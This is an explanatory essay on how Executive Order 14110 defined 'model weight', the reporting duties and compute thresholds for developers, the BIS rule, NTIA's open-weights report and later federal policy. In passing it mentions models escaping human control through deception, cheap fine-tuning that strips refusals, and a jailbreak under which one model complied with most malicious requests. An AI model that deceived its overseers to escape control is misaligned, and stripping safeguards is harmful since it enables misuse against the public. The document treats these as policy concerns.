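# "Model weights" as a legal term: the definition in Executive Order 14110

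## What are model weights, and how did the order define them?

Executive Order 14110 was a directive on artificial intelligence (AI) that US President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. It gave federal agencies many tasks, from writing guidance on safety testing to hiring AI specialists. Its opening definitions included "model weight", the technical term for the numbers that determine how a trained AI model behaves. An executive order is a written instruction that the President issues without a vote in Congress. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, a Congressional Research Service primer, that such an order has legal force only where it draws on a power that the Constitution gives the President or that Congress has delegated. A later President can generally revoke an executive order, and Donald Trump revoked this one on 20 January 2025.

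### Weights as numbers, and as a file

In the simplest case a weight is a number that sets how much one input counts. Take a model with two inputs, a and b:

output = 0.8a − 0.5b + 0.1

For a = 2 and b = 1, the model returns 1.6 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.2. Changing the first weight from 0.8 to 0.3, while keeping the same formula and inputs, changes the result to 0.6 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.2.

A neural network, the kind of model behind chatbots, chains together a vast number of such sums. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives the example of a single unit, or neuron, that receives the values 2, −1 and 3. It multiplies them by the weights −1.3, 0.6 and 0.4, adds the results to get −2.0, applies a fixed function that turns −2.0 into about 0.12, and passes 0.12 on to the next layer. A large network gets its weights through training, not by hand. The system makes a prediction, measures the error, moves each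 weight slightly up or down to reduce it, and repeats the cycle many times.

Once training ends, the weights are data like any other. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Paul Scharre, in the Center for a New American Security's commentary *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), put the cost of training at tens of millions of dollars and the cost of later modification at a few hundred. Copying the file costs almost nothing. Anyone who has the file, the code that goes with it and suitable computers can run or alter the model without the developer's consent. Ranjit Singh of the research institute Data & Society, in his contribution to Lenhart, Adams and colleagues' *Lineage Entries*, writes that governments can track uranium stockpiles far more easily than weights.

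### The July 2023 commitments

On 21 July 2023, three months before the order, the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the third commitment of *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights" from hackers and their own insiders. They agreed to treat the weights as core intellectual property, limit access to staff who needed them for their work, run a programme to detect insider threats, and store the weights in a secure environment. The administration called weights "the most essential part of an AI system" in its fact sheet, archived in AGORA as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*.

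The July promise applied only to generative models more powerful overall than any then on the market, so GPT-4's weights were not covered. Companies could still choose to publish weights. Eight more companies joined in September, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the commitments as a bridge to government action. The July text used "model weights" without defining the term.

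### The definition, phrase by phrase

Section 3(u) of the order defined a model weight as "a numerical parameter within an AI model". To count, the parameter must be one that "helps determine the model's outputs in response to inputs".

The word "numerical" limits the term to numbers, so a written description of a network or a diagram of its layers is not a weight, no matter how useful it would be to a rival.

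The order does not define "parameter", so its meaning has to come from engineering usage, where a parameter is a value that belongs to the model and stays the same from one input to the next. That usage excludes the −2.0 in Google's example. The number arises inside the model and affects the output, but the neuron computes it anew for every input, so engineers would call it an intermediate value.

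The phrase "within an AI model" depends on section 3(c), which defines an AI model as "a component of an information system that implements AI technology". The component must turn inputs into outputs by computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques. This definition is broad because any one of those techniques is enough. It also sets no minimum size, so the few hundred numbers in a spam filter and the billions in a chatbot are all model weights.

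Under "helps determine," a number need only contribute to the model's output. The words "in response to inputs" tie the definition to what happens when the model is running. Engineers choose a learning rate, a number that controls how far each round of training moves the weights. It shapes the finished model but isn't used when that model answers a question, so it probably isn't a weight under this definition.

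Section 3(u) leaves out two things. First, it defines a single weight but not the set. The order's working provisions use the plural, as in "ownership and possession of the model weights", without saying how many of a model's numbers a person must hold to possess "the weights". One number out of 70 billion is a model weight by definition but worthless in practice, and the order has no rule for harder cases, such as a person who holds half the file. Second, section 3(u) does not require that the number come from training, so a number that a programmer types in by hand can qualify. The drafters could have drawn on section 3(t), immediately before, which defines machine learning as techniques for training algorithms on data.

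### Test cases

A few cases are easy. The 0.1 in the worked example is what engineers call a bias term, a fixed amount added whatever the inputs are. Textbooks often list "weights and biases" separately, but Google's glossary classes a bias as a parameter, and it plainly moves the output, so it is a model weight under the order. Training data is not. Developers use it to set the weights, but the documents and images themselves are not numerical parameters of the resulting model. Source code falls outside as well: the instruction "multiply a by the first number, b by the second, and add the third" is not a number. (If a programmer writes 0.8 directly into the code, the 0.8 can still be a weight, though the lines around it are not.)

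Whether a regression coefficient counts as a model weight depends on where it is used. Regression is a standard statistical method that fits a formula much like the worked example to data, and section 3(c) expressly covers statistical techniques. A coefficient in a bank's automated lending software very probably counts. The same coefficient printed in an economics journal probably does not, because it isn't part of an information system and doesn't implement AI technology. The order's definition of AI, in section 3(b), is loose enough that separating the two cases is a matter of judgment.

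The definition is harder to apply to some results of fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. According to Google, fine-tuning can change all of a model's parameters, change only some of them, or add new layers. Developers often distribute the additions as a small separate file, which does nothing until someone attaches it to the original model. Once attached, its numbers meet every part of the definition. The text does not settle whether they also meet it while the file is stored on its own, but the better reading is that they do. The main file of weights also computes nothing by itself, yet the order treats weights as things that a company can possess and protect, or that someone can post on the Internet. Those provisions would have little to apply to if numbers counted as weights only while the model was running.

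Engineers can compress a model by rounding each weight so that it takes up less space. For example, 70 billion weights fill 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, but only 35 gigabytes at half a byte each. The rounded values are still numerical parameters that help determine the model's outputs, so the definition covers them. The order does not specify whether a rounded copy is the same model as the original, which would matter to anyone trying to establish who holds a particular model's weights.

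Temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a chatbot's choice of words, is the most awkward case. According to Google Cloud's *Adjust parameter values*, the system always picks the most probable option at a temperature of 0. Temperature is a number, it affects the text that comes out, and Google Cloud calls it a parameter. The word "within" probably keeps it out of section 3(u), because the model produces a list of probabilities and temperature governs how the surrounding software draws from that list. But if the "output" is the finished sentence rather than the list, sampling is part of producing it, and a literal reader could count temperature as a weight. The definition has no training requirement, so temperature isn't excluded just because users choose it whereas training sets the weights. The same goes for a classification threshold, such as the score above which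 a filter marks an email as spam, which Google's glossary describes as a value "that a human chooses".

None of this caused significant practical problems for the order's own use of the term. A company asked about its weights would think of the large file, and temperature settings didn't need protection from espionage.

### Where the duties came from

Section 3(u) required nothing of anyone. It fixed the meaning of a term "for purposes of this order", and a company with a million model weights on its servers owed the government nothing on that account. The term had practical effect in two places, a duty on developers to report who held their weights and how they protected them, and a government study of weights that anyone can download. Both concerned only a "dual-use foundation model", which section 3(k) defines by several conditions that a model must meet together:

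- It is an AI model in the sense of section 3(c), trained on "broad data". A system trained only on chest X-rays would not qualify.
- It "generally uses self-supervision", meaning training in which the data supplies its own answers, as when a model learns to predict the next word of a text. "Generally" makes this a description more than a strict test.
- It contains "at least tens of billions of parameters". A model with 70 billion passes and one with 7 billion fails, but the order does not say whether 12 billion is enough. Compression makes no difference here, because rounding a weight does not remove it.
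- It is applicable across a wide range of contexts.
- It performs at a high level, or "could be easily modified" to do so, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, to national economic security, or to national public health or safety.

The order gives three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to create or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and escaping human control through deception. The words "such as" show that other tasks could count.

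Much of the first half of this definition is borrowed from the Stanford researchers who coined the term "foundation model." Their definition, which Miranda Bogen quotes in her entry for Lenhart and colleagues, already included broad data, self-supervision and a wide range of tasks. The order added the criteria for parameter count and danger. "Dual-use" is an older term for technology that serves both good and harmful ends, such as fertilizer chemistry, and Singh observes that the order narrowed it to a short list of security threats. Discrimination and disinformation, for instance, do not make a model dual-use under section 3(k).

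Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and Scharre explains the phrase "could be easily modified" by saying that others can cheaply train those refusals away. A model that refuses dangerous requests on release can therefore still meet the definition if a little fine-tuning would make it good at something dangerous. The order does not specify how much money, time or skill a modification can take and still count as "easily" made.

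The definition's closing sentence includes models with the dangerous ability "even if they are provided to end users with technical safeguards" meant to stop people from exploiting it. A developer therefore could not avoid the definition by adding a filter or training the model to refuse. This makes sense for a rule concerned with weights, because a filter on a company's website offers no protection once somebody has copied the file and is running it elsewhere.

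Section 3(k) is hard to apply because, although anyone with the weights file can count a model's parameters, whether the model shows "high levels of performance" at a dangerous task is a matter of judgment. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes that developers generally cannot measure a model's capabilities until they have trained it, yet the reporting duty also covered companies that only intended to build such a model. The order therefore told the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting. Until those were set, it relied on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, which a company could estimate in advance.

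## What did developers have to report about their weights?

Section 4.2(a)(i) of the order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to start requiring reports from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop potential dual-use foundation models". Under the White House text, these companies had to report "on an ongoing basis" about their training work, their weights and their safety tests.

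Companies had to describe their current and planned training activities and how they protected the training process against sophisticated attackers. They also had to report "the ownership and possession of the model weights" for any dual-use foundation models, along with the physical and cybersecurity measures that protected those weights. Finally, they had to give the results of red-team testing, in which testers probe a model for flaws and dangerous abilities as an adversary would, and say what they had done in response. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had already run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication.

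The order required a company to report how it protected its weights, but not to hand them over or protect them to any particular standard. A developer with little or no security would have satisfied the weights clause by reporting that.

### Ownership and possession

The order doesn't define "ownership" or "possession", and both words are hard to apply to a file that several companies can hold at once. Suppose a developer trains a model, stores the weights on servers rented from a cloud company, and licenses a copy to a partner that runs the model on its own machines. In everyday terms, the developer owns the weights and the partner possesses a copy it doesn't own, though lawyers could argue over whether the developer owns a copyright, a trade secret or only some rights under a contract.

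Whether the cloud company "possesses" the weights is harder to determine. It owns the disks that store the weights, so it has physical custody. But if the developer encrypted the file and kept the key, the cloud company can't read or run them. The answer depends on whether "possesses" means custody or control, and the order doesn't specify which. A cautious developer would have reported all three companies.

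The clause also leaves open whose security measures the developer must report. The developer can describe its own, but it may have no right to inspect its partner's. Because the clause refers to "any" dual-use foundation models, a literal reading could require a developer to report on a rival's weights that it had downloaded for comparison. A more sensible reading limits the clause to the developer's own models.

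Only the developer had to report on a model's weights, because the duty applied to companies that were developing a model or intended to. Holding the weights did not by itself create a duty to report, whether the holder was the partner, the cloud company, or someone who had bought or stolen a copy. The rule for computing clusters, the large groups of linked machines on which companies train models, was broader. Section 4.2(a)(ii) applied to companies, individuals and other organizations that "acquire, develop, or possess" a large enough cluster. The cloud company might therefore have had to report the location and total computing power of its machines, but not the weights stored there. The government would learn who else held a model's weights only if the developer knew and reported it, and a developer that had published its weights online could not have listed the holders.

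### The compute thresholds

Until the Secretary set other conditions, section 4.2(b) required reports for any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA.

Engineers usually estimate training compute by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens (words or fragments of words) and then by 6. Making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the estimate is:

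6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24

That is about one-sixteenth of the general threshold, so the model would not have triggered a report. With the same amount of data, a model would have needed about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach 10^26. The law firm Morrison Foerster calculated in a client note, *The AI Executive Order*, that the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had used about 318 times less compute than the threshold. The firm also cited a *Time* report that officials had set the threshold to exclude existing models but probably cover the next generation.

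For clusters, the interim reporting threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, on machines in a single data center joined by links faster than 100 gigabits per second. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 11.6 days.

The thresholds use compute as a stand-in for dangerous ability, which is central to the definition of a dual-use foundation model, but compute and ability don't always match. The 70-billion-parameter model in the calculation is big enough to meet the definition, and it could meet the rest if it were good at finding and exploiting software flaws, yet the interim rule would not have required its developer to report it. The rule could also cover a model that was trained with 10^26 operations but turned out to be mediocre at anything dangerous.

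Morrison Foerster noticed that section 4.2(b) does not list being a dual-use foundation model among its conditions, although the required disclosures concern only such models. The firm thought the drafters probably assumed that any model over the threshold would meet the definition. That is plausible for a general chatbot but much less so for a biological model. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens of DNA uses about 1.3 × 10^23 operations, which exceeds the biological threshold. However, it falls short of "tens of billions of parameters", and DNA alone is hardly "broad data". Requiring models to meet the definition as well would give the lower biological threshold little effect, so the better reading is that exceeding the threshold was enough. The word "potential" in section 4.2(a) somewhat supports this reading.

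Morrison Foerster expected some companies to build models just below the compute threshold, much as the chipmaker Nvidia had designed chips to fall just below the limits in US export restrictions.

### The survey of January 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that also runs export controls, was responsible for collecting the reports. It acted under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the President require information from companies for national defense. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the plan at an event held by Stanford's Hoover Institution, according to Akin's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models.

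Little about the survey is public. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, an Institute for Law & AI memo written before BIS proposed its rule, found only brief social media statements in which the Commerce Department said companies had to report "vital information", especially safety test results. When BIS described the survey that September, it gave the date and the legal basis but not the number of recipients or a summary of their answers. The Defense Production Act bars the government from disclosing such answers unless the President determines that withholding them is contrary to the national defense.

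Some of the questions can be inferred from later complaints by SIIA, a trade association for software and information companies. Its *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) suggests that BIS asked for scores on general performance benchmarks and for details of dangerous-capability tests, safety measures, possible pauses in development and the role of outside evaluators. SIIA did not discuss any question on weights. There is no public record of how BIS worded those questions or whether it told companies what "possession" meant.

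### The proposed rule

BIS next tried to make the one-off survey a regular one by publishing a proposed rule in the Federal Register on 11 September 2024. A proposed rule is a draft for public comment and is not binding until the agency issues a final version.

Under the draft, a US company or individual would have to email BIS each quarter if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. Acquiring a large cluster would trigger the same notice. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to fix an incomplete answer and seven to respond to requests for clarification. BIS left models trained mainly on biological data to a separate survey.

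BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds for models and clusters, and noted that the compute threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use". It estimated the total reporting burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours per company if 15 had to report. Companies' answers would be confidential under the Defense Production Act.

The draft repeated the order's clause on weights almost word for word and again left "ownership" and "possession" undefined. It also tied the questions to training runs and clusters, so a developer might not have to report what it did with the weights later. If the developer in the earlier example finished training, answered BIS's questions, and licensed its weights to the partner a year later, the regulatory text would let it affirm that it had nothing to report, because licensing was not one of the activities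 that triggered a notice. After seven consecutive quarters of such affirmations, it could stop filing. The introduction to the rule described a stricter requirement, under which companies would report "any additions, updates, or changes" to their earlier information. BIS would have needed to reconcile the two before it could rely on the reports to track who held a model's weights.

BIS also added a fourth topic, covering other information about the safety and reliability of these models, "or activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security". The introduction listed this topic among those that the order required, but section 4.2(a)(i) contains only three. The rule also provided that BIS's questions "may not be limited to" the listed topics. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, saw this flexibility as a large part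 of the rule's importance, because BIS could change its questions as the technology changed. The same wording meant that companies could not tell in advance what they would have to disclose.

### A second definition of weights

The proposed rule copied the order's definitions of "AI model" and "dual-use foundation model" but not its definition of "model weight", which BIS instead defined as "the numerical parameters used in the layers of a neural network".

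The new wording is narrower because it covers only neural networks. It excludes the regression coefficient in a bank's lending software, which very probably counted under the order. Temperature, which was hard to classify under the order, is also easier to exclude. It acts on the model's list of probabilities after the last layer has produced it, so a reader no longer has to decide what counts as the model's "output".

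BIS dropped the requirement that a weight help determine the model's outputs in response to inputs. A number in a layer would therefore count even if it had no effect on any output, as when engineers disable a connection but leave its value in the file. Neither definition required that training produce the number. Many networks contain a tiny constant that a programmer adds to prevent division by zero, and a literal reader could call that a weight under either definition.

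BIS's plural, "the numerical parameters", is better than the singular because it more naturally refers to the whole set, which is what a company owns, stores and tries to protect. It still leaves unclear whether someone who holds half the file possesses the weights. For the models the rule was meant to reach, the two definitions would have given nearly the same result, since training runs on that scale produce neural networks.

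### What the commenters wanted

Most of the industry comments were about workload and secrecy. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for annual reports instead of quarterly ones. *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) asked for annual or twice-yearly reports and 60 days to answer questions, and argued that 333 hours per company vastly underestimated the work. It also asked for consistent guidance on measuring compute and a simple way to confirm that a previously reported model or cluster was still operating. According to Bullock, Anthropic asked for twice-yearly reports, more time to respond and changes to some definitions, while OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only standardized information relevant to national security. Neither company objected to mandatory reporting itself.

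Secrecy was a serious concern because a full answer about weights would tell a thief where they were stored and how they were protected. CCIA asked BIS to state that the reports were exempt from public records requests, and SIIA asked it to clarify whether they would be. Both objected to sending the reports by email. SIIA warned that encrypting an attachment is little help if the password arrives in the same inbox. In March 2024, Representative Nancy Mace had repeated a warning from John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution that the reports could become a "target list" for foreign hackers. She also pointed out that hackers had broken into Raimondo's email account the year before.

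The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, thought the rule required too little. Its comment, *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), proposed that companies report unforeseen dangerous abilities within a week of discovering them and submit the raw data from their red-team tests. It also proposed a confidential channel for employees to contact BIS directly, which would have given BIS some check on the answers it otherwise had to take from the companies.

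### Did the Defense Production Act allow the reports?

Section 705 of the Act lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" when the President judges it necessary or appropriate to enforce or administer the Act. This power expressly covers studies of whether US industry can support the national defense. Congress has expanded the definition of "national defense" over the years to include homeland security and critical infrastructure protection.

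BIS argued in the proposed rule that makers of military equipment, intelligence sensors and cybersecurity software already used AI and would need the most capable models to stay competitive. The government therefore had to know who was building such models and whether the models were reliable and secure against attack. The questions about weights fit this reasoning fairly well, since the military can't depend on a model that an adversary has tampered with. BIS also cited the need to prevent foreign adversaries from stealing models.

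Republican politicians attacked the idea before the survey went out. "There's not a national emergency" on AI, Senator Mike Rounds said in Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order* (2024). Utah Attorney General Sean Reyes then led a letter from 20 states arguing that the Act lets a President order the production of military materials but not supervise the development of a new technology. At a hearing on 21 March, recorded in the House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024), Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, said that the United States had no shortage of AI and that the reports would not produce more. He added that the President could not use the Act to act before Congress, which was considering 28 AI bills.

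The objection that there was no emergency is weak. Section 705 does not mention an emergency, and the Act's stated purposes include meeting defense needs in peacetime. The lack of a shortage isn't decisive either, because the power to study an industry would be of little use if the government had to prove a shortage before asking questions.

In *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center, Mehra (2025) accepts that section 705 is broad but stresses that information sought under it must help administer the Act, whose purpose is to secure critical goods and services for defense. She relies on *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, in which a federal appeals court required a clear "nexus" between a presidential order and the goals of the statute behind it. In her view, the reports looked more like preparation for future regulation. She also argues that weights are not "critical infrastructure",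 because Presidents have used the Act to deal with shortages and other tangible needs.

Some of Mehra's evidence is not relevant. She links the reports to the order's aims on bias, content labeling and jobs, but those come from its general statements of policy. Section 4.2 itself refers to national defense and critical infrastructure, and the tests it lists are mostly about security. Mehra also suggests that a court might apply the major questions doctrine, under which agencies need clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political significance. Such significance would be hard to show for paperwork affecting at most 15 companies, even if BIS underestimated the hours. BIS's open-ended fourth topic is better evidence for her view, since it could cover information only loosely connected to defense supply.

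Bullock, who thought the reports lawful, answers that nothing in the Act limits section 705 to single surveys or to military production. He notes that presidents of both parties had used the Act for other purposes, such as supplying natural gas to California during the energy crisis of 2000–2001. But he and the LawAI memo both concede that permanent reporting was unusual. BIS had mostly used section 705 for one-time studies of particular industries, including one of AI in 1994. President George H. W. Bush had objected in 1992 that collecting such data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" on Americans who own and work in businesses.

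At the March hearing, Nicol Turner Lee of Brookings argued that using the Act was justified because Congress had not legislated. Congress's inaction may explain why the administration turned to a 1950 statute, but it doesn't widen the statute's meaning. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported the reports and urged Congress to authorize them explicitly, which would have removed the main legal doubt. Bullock expected that any lawsuit would have to come from a company required to report, and the leading developers showed no interest in suing.

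## What did the government conclude about weights that anyone can download?

Section 4.6 of the order dealt with dual-use foundation models whose weights are "widely available". It cited both substantial benefits to innovation and substantial security risks, "such as the removal of safeguards within the model". The Commerce Department had 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to consult the public and send the President a report with recommendations. The consultation had to cover the danger of people fine-tuning these models or removing their safeguards, the benefits for research, and possible voluntary, regulatory and international measures. Section 4.6 did not stop anyone from publishing weights or tell Commerce to draft a rule that would.

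The work went to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that advises the President on telecommunications and information policy. On 26 February 2024, NTIA published a request for comment in the Federal Register, with nine numbered questions and a deadline of 27 March. The questions included how long open models take to match closed ones, and whether anyone could regain control of weights that had already spread. NTIA received 332 comments, held two public events, and published its findings on 30 July in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024).

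### What counts as "widely available"

The order gave weights "publicly posted on the Internet" as an example of "widely available" weights but did not define the phrase. In its request for comment, NTIA acknowledged that the term had no agreed meaning and asked whether to define it by the number of holders, such as 10,000 or 1 million, but it did not adopt a threshold. A model qualifies under NTIA's *Glossary* if its weights "have been released openly to the public", through downloads or "other mechanisms".

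This test depends on who may obtain the file, not on how many people do. A publicly posted model would qualify even if nobody had downloaded it, but one shared only with 10,000 vetted researchers would not. Stolen weights are a harder case, because a thief who posts them makes them as available as any others, but "released" suggests a decision by the developer. NTIA had asked about weights that become available "inadvertently", but the glossary does not resolve the question.

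The glossary also makes the order's definition of a model weight plural: "numerical parameters within an AI model that helps determine the model's output". NTIA had marked its changes with brackets in the request for comment. In the glossary, it dropped the brackets, presented the altered wording as a quotation from the order, and left the verb "helps" singular. The plural is still an improvement, as it was in BIS's proposed rule.

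NTIA added that weights include those of the pre-trained model, fine-tuned models, and "intermediate checkpoints", which are copies saved partway through training. A developer who posts a partly trained copy has therefore published model weights, and so has a customer who posts a fine-tuned version.

NTIA set the minimum size for the models it studied at 10 billion parameters, based on the order's phrase "at least tens of billions of parameters". It was less strict about the requirement that a model have dangerous abilities. It called Mixtral 8x7b, a model from the French company Mistral AI, a dual-use foundation model. Yet it found no current model that gave people more help with weapons of mass destruction than the Internet did, and it was unsure how much open models added to cyberattacks. On a strict reading, perhaps no open-weight model met the order's definition in July 2024. NTIA still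 studied the large ones, which made sense because the report was meant to guide policy on their successors.

### Marginal risk, step by step

NTIA counted only marginal risks, meaning those that open weights add to what closed models and other technology already pose. A risk had to pass three comparisons:

1. It must be greater for a dual-use foundation model with open weights than for one with closed weights.
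2. It must be greater than the risk from technology outside the definition, such as search engines or models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.
3. It must come from future releases, over and above the open models already in circulation. NTIA applied this condition mainly to proposals for restricting weights, since a restriction cannot reach copies that people already have.

In the first comparison, open weights seem riskier than closed models when someone without scientific training wants help making a biological weapon. A person who holds the weights can remove the model's refusals, fine-tune it on specialist data and pass the result on without the developer's knowledge. Users of closed models can sometimes get around refusals with cleverly worded prompts, known as jailbreaks, but the company can screen what they send. NTIA could not say how large the difference in risk was and listed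 it as a subject for research.

NTIA wrote that no current model, open or closed, offered "uplift" over sources already on the Internet for tasks such as creating a pathogen. If that was right, the marginal risk from open weights in July 2024 was close to zero, even if people could easily remove the safeguards. NTIA added that information may not be the main obstacle, because producing a pathogen also takes expertise and laboratory equipment. It was more cautious about biological design tools, models that work with material such as DNA sequences, because they could create new information instead of repeating what is already published. Few of these tools had reached 10 billion parameters, but NTIA thought capable ones deserved attention at any size.

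The third comparison is about what the next model would add. NTIA said its answer could change if models were trained on confidential or specially selected weapons-related data, or became much better at reasoning over many steps. It could not test future models, and it admitted that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after a dangerous model had been released.

The method can also miss risk that builds up gradually. If each release is only slightly more dangerous than the last, no single release adds much risk, even though the total keeps growing. NTIA wrote that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute another equally unsafe one, but it did not say how to add up a series of small increases in risk.

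### The benefits

NTIA found that open weights let universities, nonprofits and small companies take part in AI research they could not otherwise afford, and that they reduce the market power of a few large developers. They also let users run a model on their own computers, so a hospital or bank doesn't have to send confidential records to an outside company. Safety researchers can examine the weights directly, for example to study how a model works internally or why attempts to watermark its output fail, and outside auditors can check a developer's claims.

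In cybersecurity, defenders can adapt an open model to their own systems. NTIA's example was Security-BERT, a tool for detecting threats. It is a weak example by NTIA's own method, because it is based on BERT, a family of Google models with at most about 340 million parameters, far below the 10 billion threshold. NTIA also noted that many developers do their most effective defensive research internally, which limits how much of the benefit can be credited to open weights.

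### The recommendation

NTIA considered restricting open weights, promoting them without reservation, and monitoring them while keeping the option to restrict them. It chose monitoring. NTIA concluded in its *Recommendations* that the evidence did not show that restrictions were appropriate at that time, "nor that restrictions will never be appropriate in the future". It proposed a three-part programme.

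To collect evidence, the government would support research and encourage audits of powerful models, or require the audits where it had the authority. The audits would include closed models, because what the best closed models can do now is a good guide to what open models will be able to do later. For each risk, officials would keep a list of early indicators, a threshold for each, and possible responses.

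To evaluate the evidence, officials would compare the indicators with the thresholds and measure what NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and open models matching it. NTIA warned against relying on model size alone. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, was too small for the order's definition but beat the company's older 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a number of benchmarks.

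**Acting on it.** If a threshold was passed and the marginal risks substantially outweighed the benefits, the government could respond in several ways:

- bar a model from public distribution altogether, including access through the developer's own servers;
- allow the public to use a hosted model but not download its weights;
- require a license before release, or limit the weights to approved users;
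- make hosting platforms take down restricted weights;
- leave the weights alone and act elsewhere, for instance by controlling physical materials or improving filters for fraudulent email.

NTIA offered a sample monitoring template but did not set the thresholds on which the programme would depend. It wrote that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks, and it did not examine in detail whether existing law allowed the restrictions it listed.

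### Arguments for and against restriction

The strongest argument for restricting open weights is that nobody can recall them. A hosting site can delete a file, but anyone who has already downloaded it can keep sharing it. Mistral distributed Mixtral through BitTorrent, which passes files directly between users and has no central point of control. NTIA replied that a ban would make it harder to learn about risks, because researchers and regulators do so by studying open models. That is a fair reason not to ban models that pose little extra danger, but a much weaker one for models already known to be dangerous, which NTIA itself wanted the option to restrict.

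Critics also point out that users can train away an open model's safeguards. Supporters answer that people jailbreak closed models too, but a company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse, close accounts and repair the flaw, while the developer of an open model can do none of these things for copies already downloaded. NTIA acknowledged this difference. Legal orders can still provide some check on the largest open models, because people usually run them in commercial data centers.

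Supporters of open weights have a better argument about other countries. NTIA accepted that restrictions would depend heavily on international agreement, since a US ban would not stop a foreign developer from publishing equally capable weights. Daniel Castro, a technology policy analyst, told FedScoop in 2025 that supporting open models would spread US tools and standards abroad. In December 2026, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower AI costs across industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

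Some opponents worry about the economic system that open weights would create. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who warned that "full AI communism" could follow if open weights became the norm. Krywko suggests that publishing weights can have a commercial motive. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI had run short of computing capacity for its Kimi K3 model, and releasing the weights would let other organizations run it on their own machines.

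### Federal policy since the report

Less than six months after NTIA reported, President Trump revoked the order. His administration's July 2025 plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), encourages open-source and open-weight AI. It gives several of the same reasons as NTIA, including research and the protection of sensitive data, and adds that open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards. The plan lets developers choose between open and closed release. It also tasks NTIA, which a year earlier had left open the option of restrictions, with helping small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models.

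On 2 June 2026, Trump signed a second order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which dealt with the cyber abilities of the most advanced models. It directed agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. This part of the order expressly did not authorize mandatory licensing for the "publication, release, or distribution" of models. Licensing before release had been one of NTIA's possible responses.

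The framework appears to exempt open weights, as *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported in August. China's state news agency reported that the tests would cover closed US models with the most advanced cyber abilities, and that open-weight models might face review later if their abilities jumped (Xinhua, 2026, *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型*). The details are uncertain because the administration had still not published the framework in October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*).

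One argument for the exemption is that, if open models trail closed ones, testing the closed ones gives officials an early look at what open models will soon be able to do, as NTIA had recommended. But a later review could not undo a release, so the government has to review an open-weight model before publication if it wants the option of keeping the weights private.

### What CAISI has tested

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the U.S. AI Safety Institute, is the part of the Commerce Department that tests advanced models. The Action Plan directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and the leading ones are mostly open-weight.

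In September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four US models on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US models. This result matters more to a business building a product on DeepSeek than it does for deliberate misuse, because someone with the weights can remove a model's refusals without a jailbreak. In November, CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, though behind the leading US models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*.

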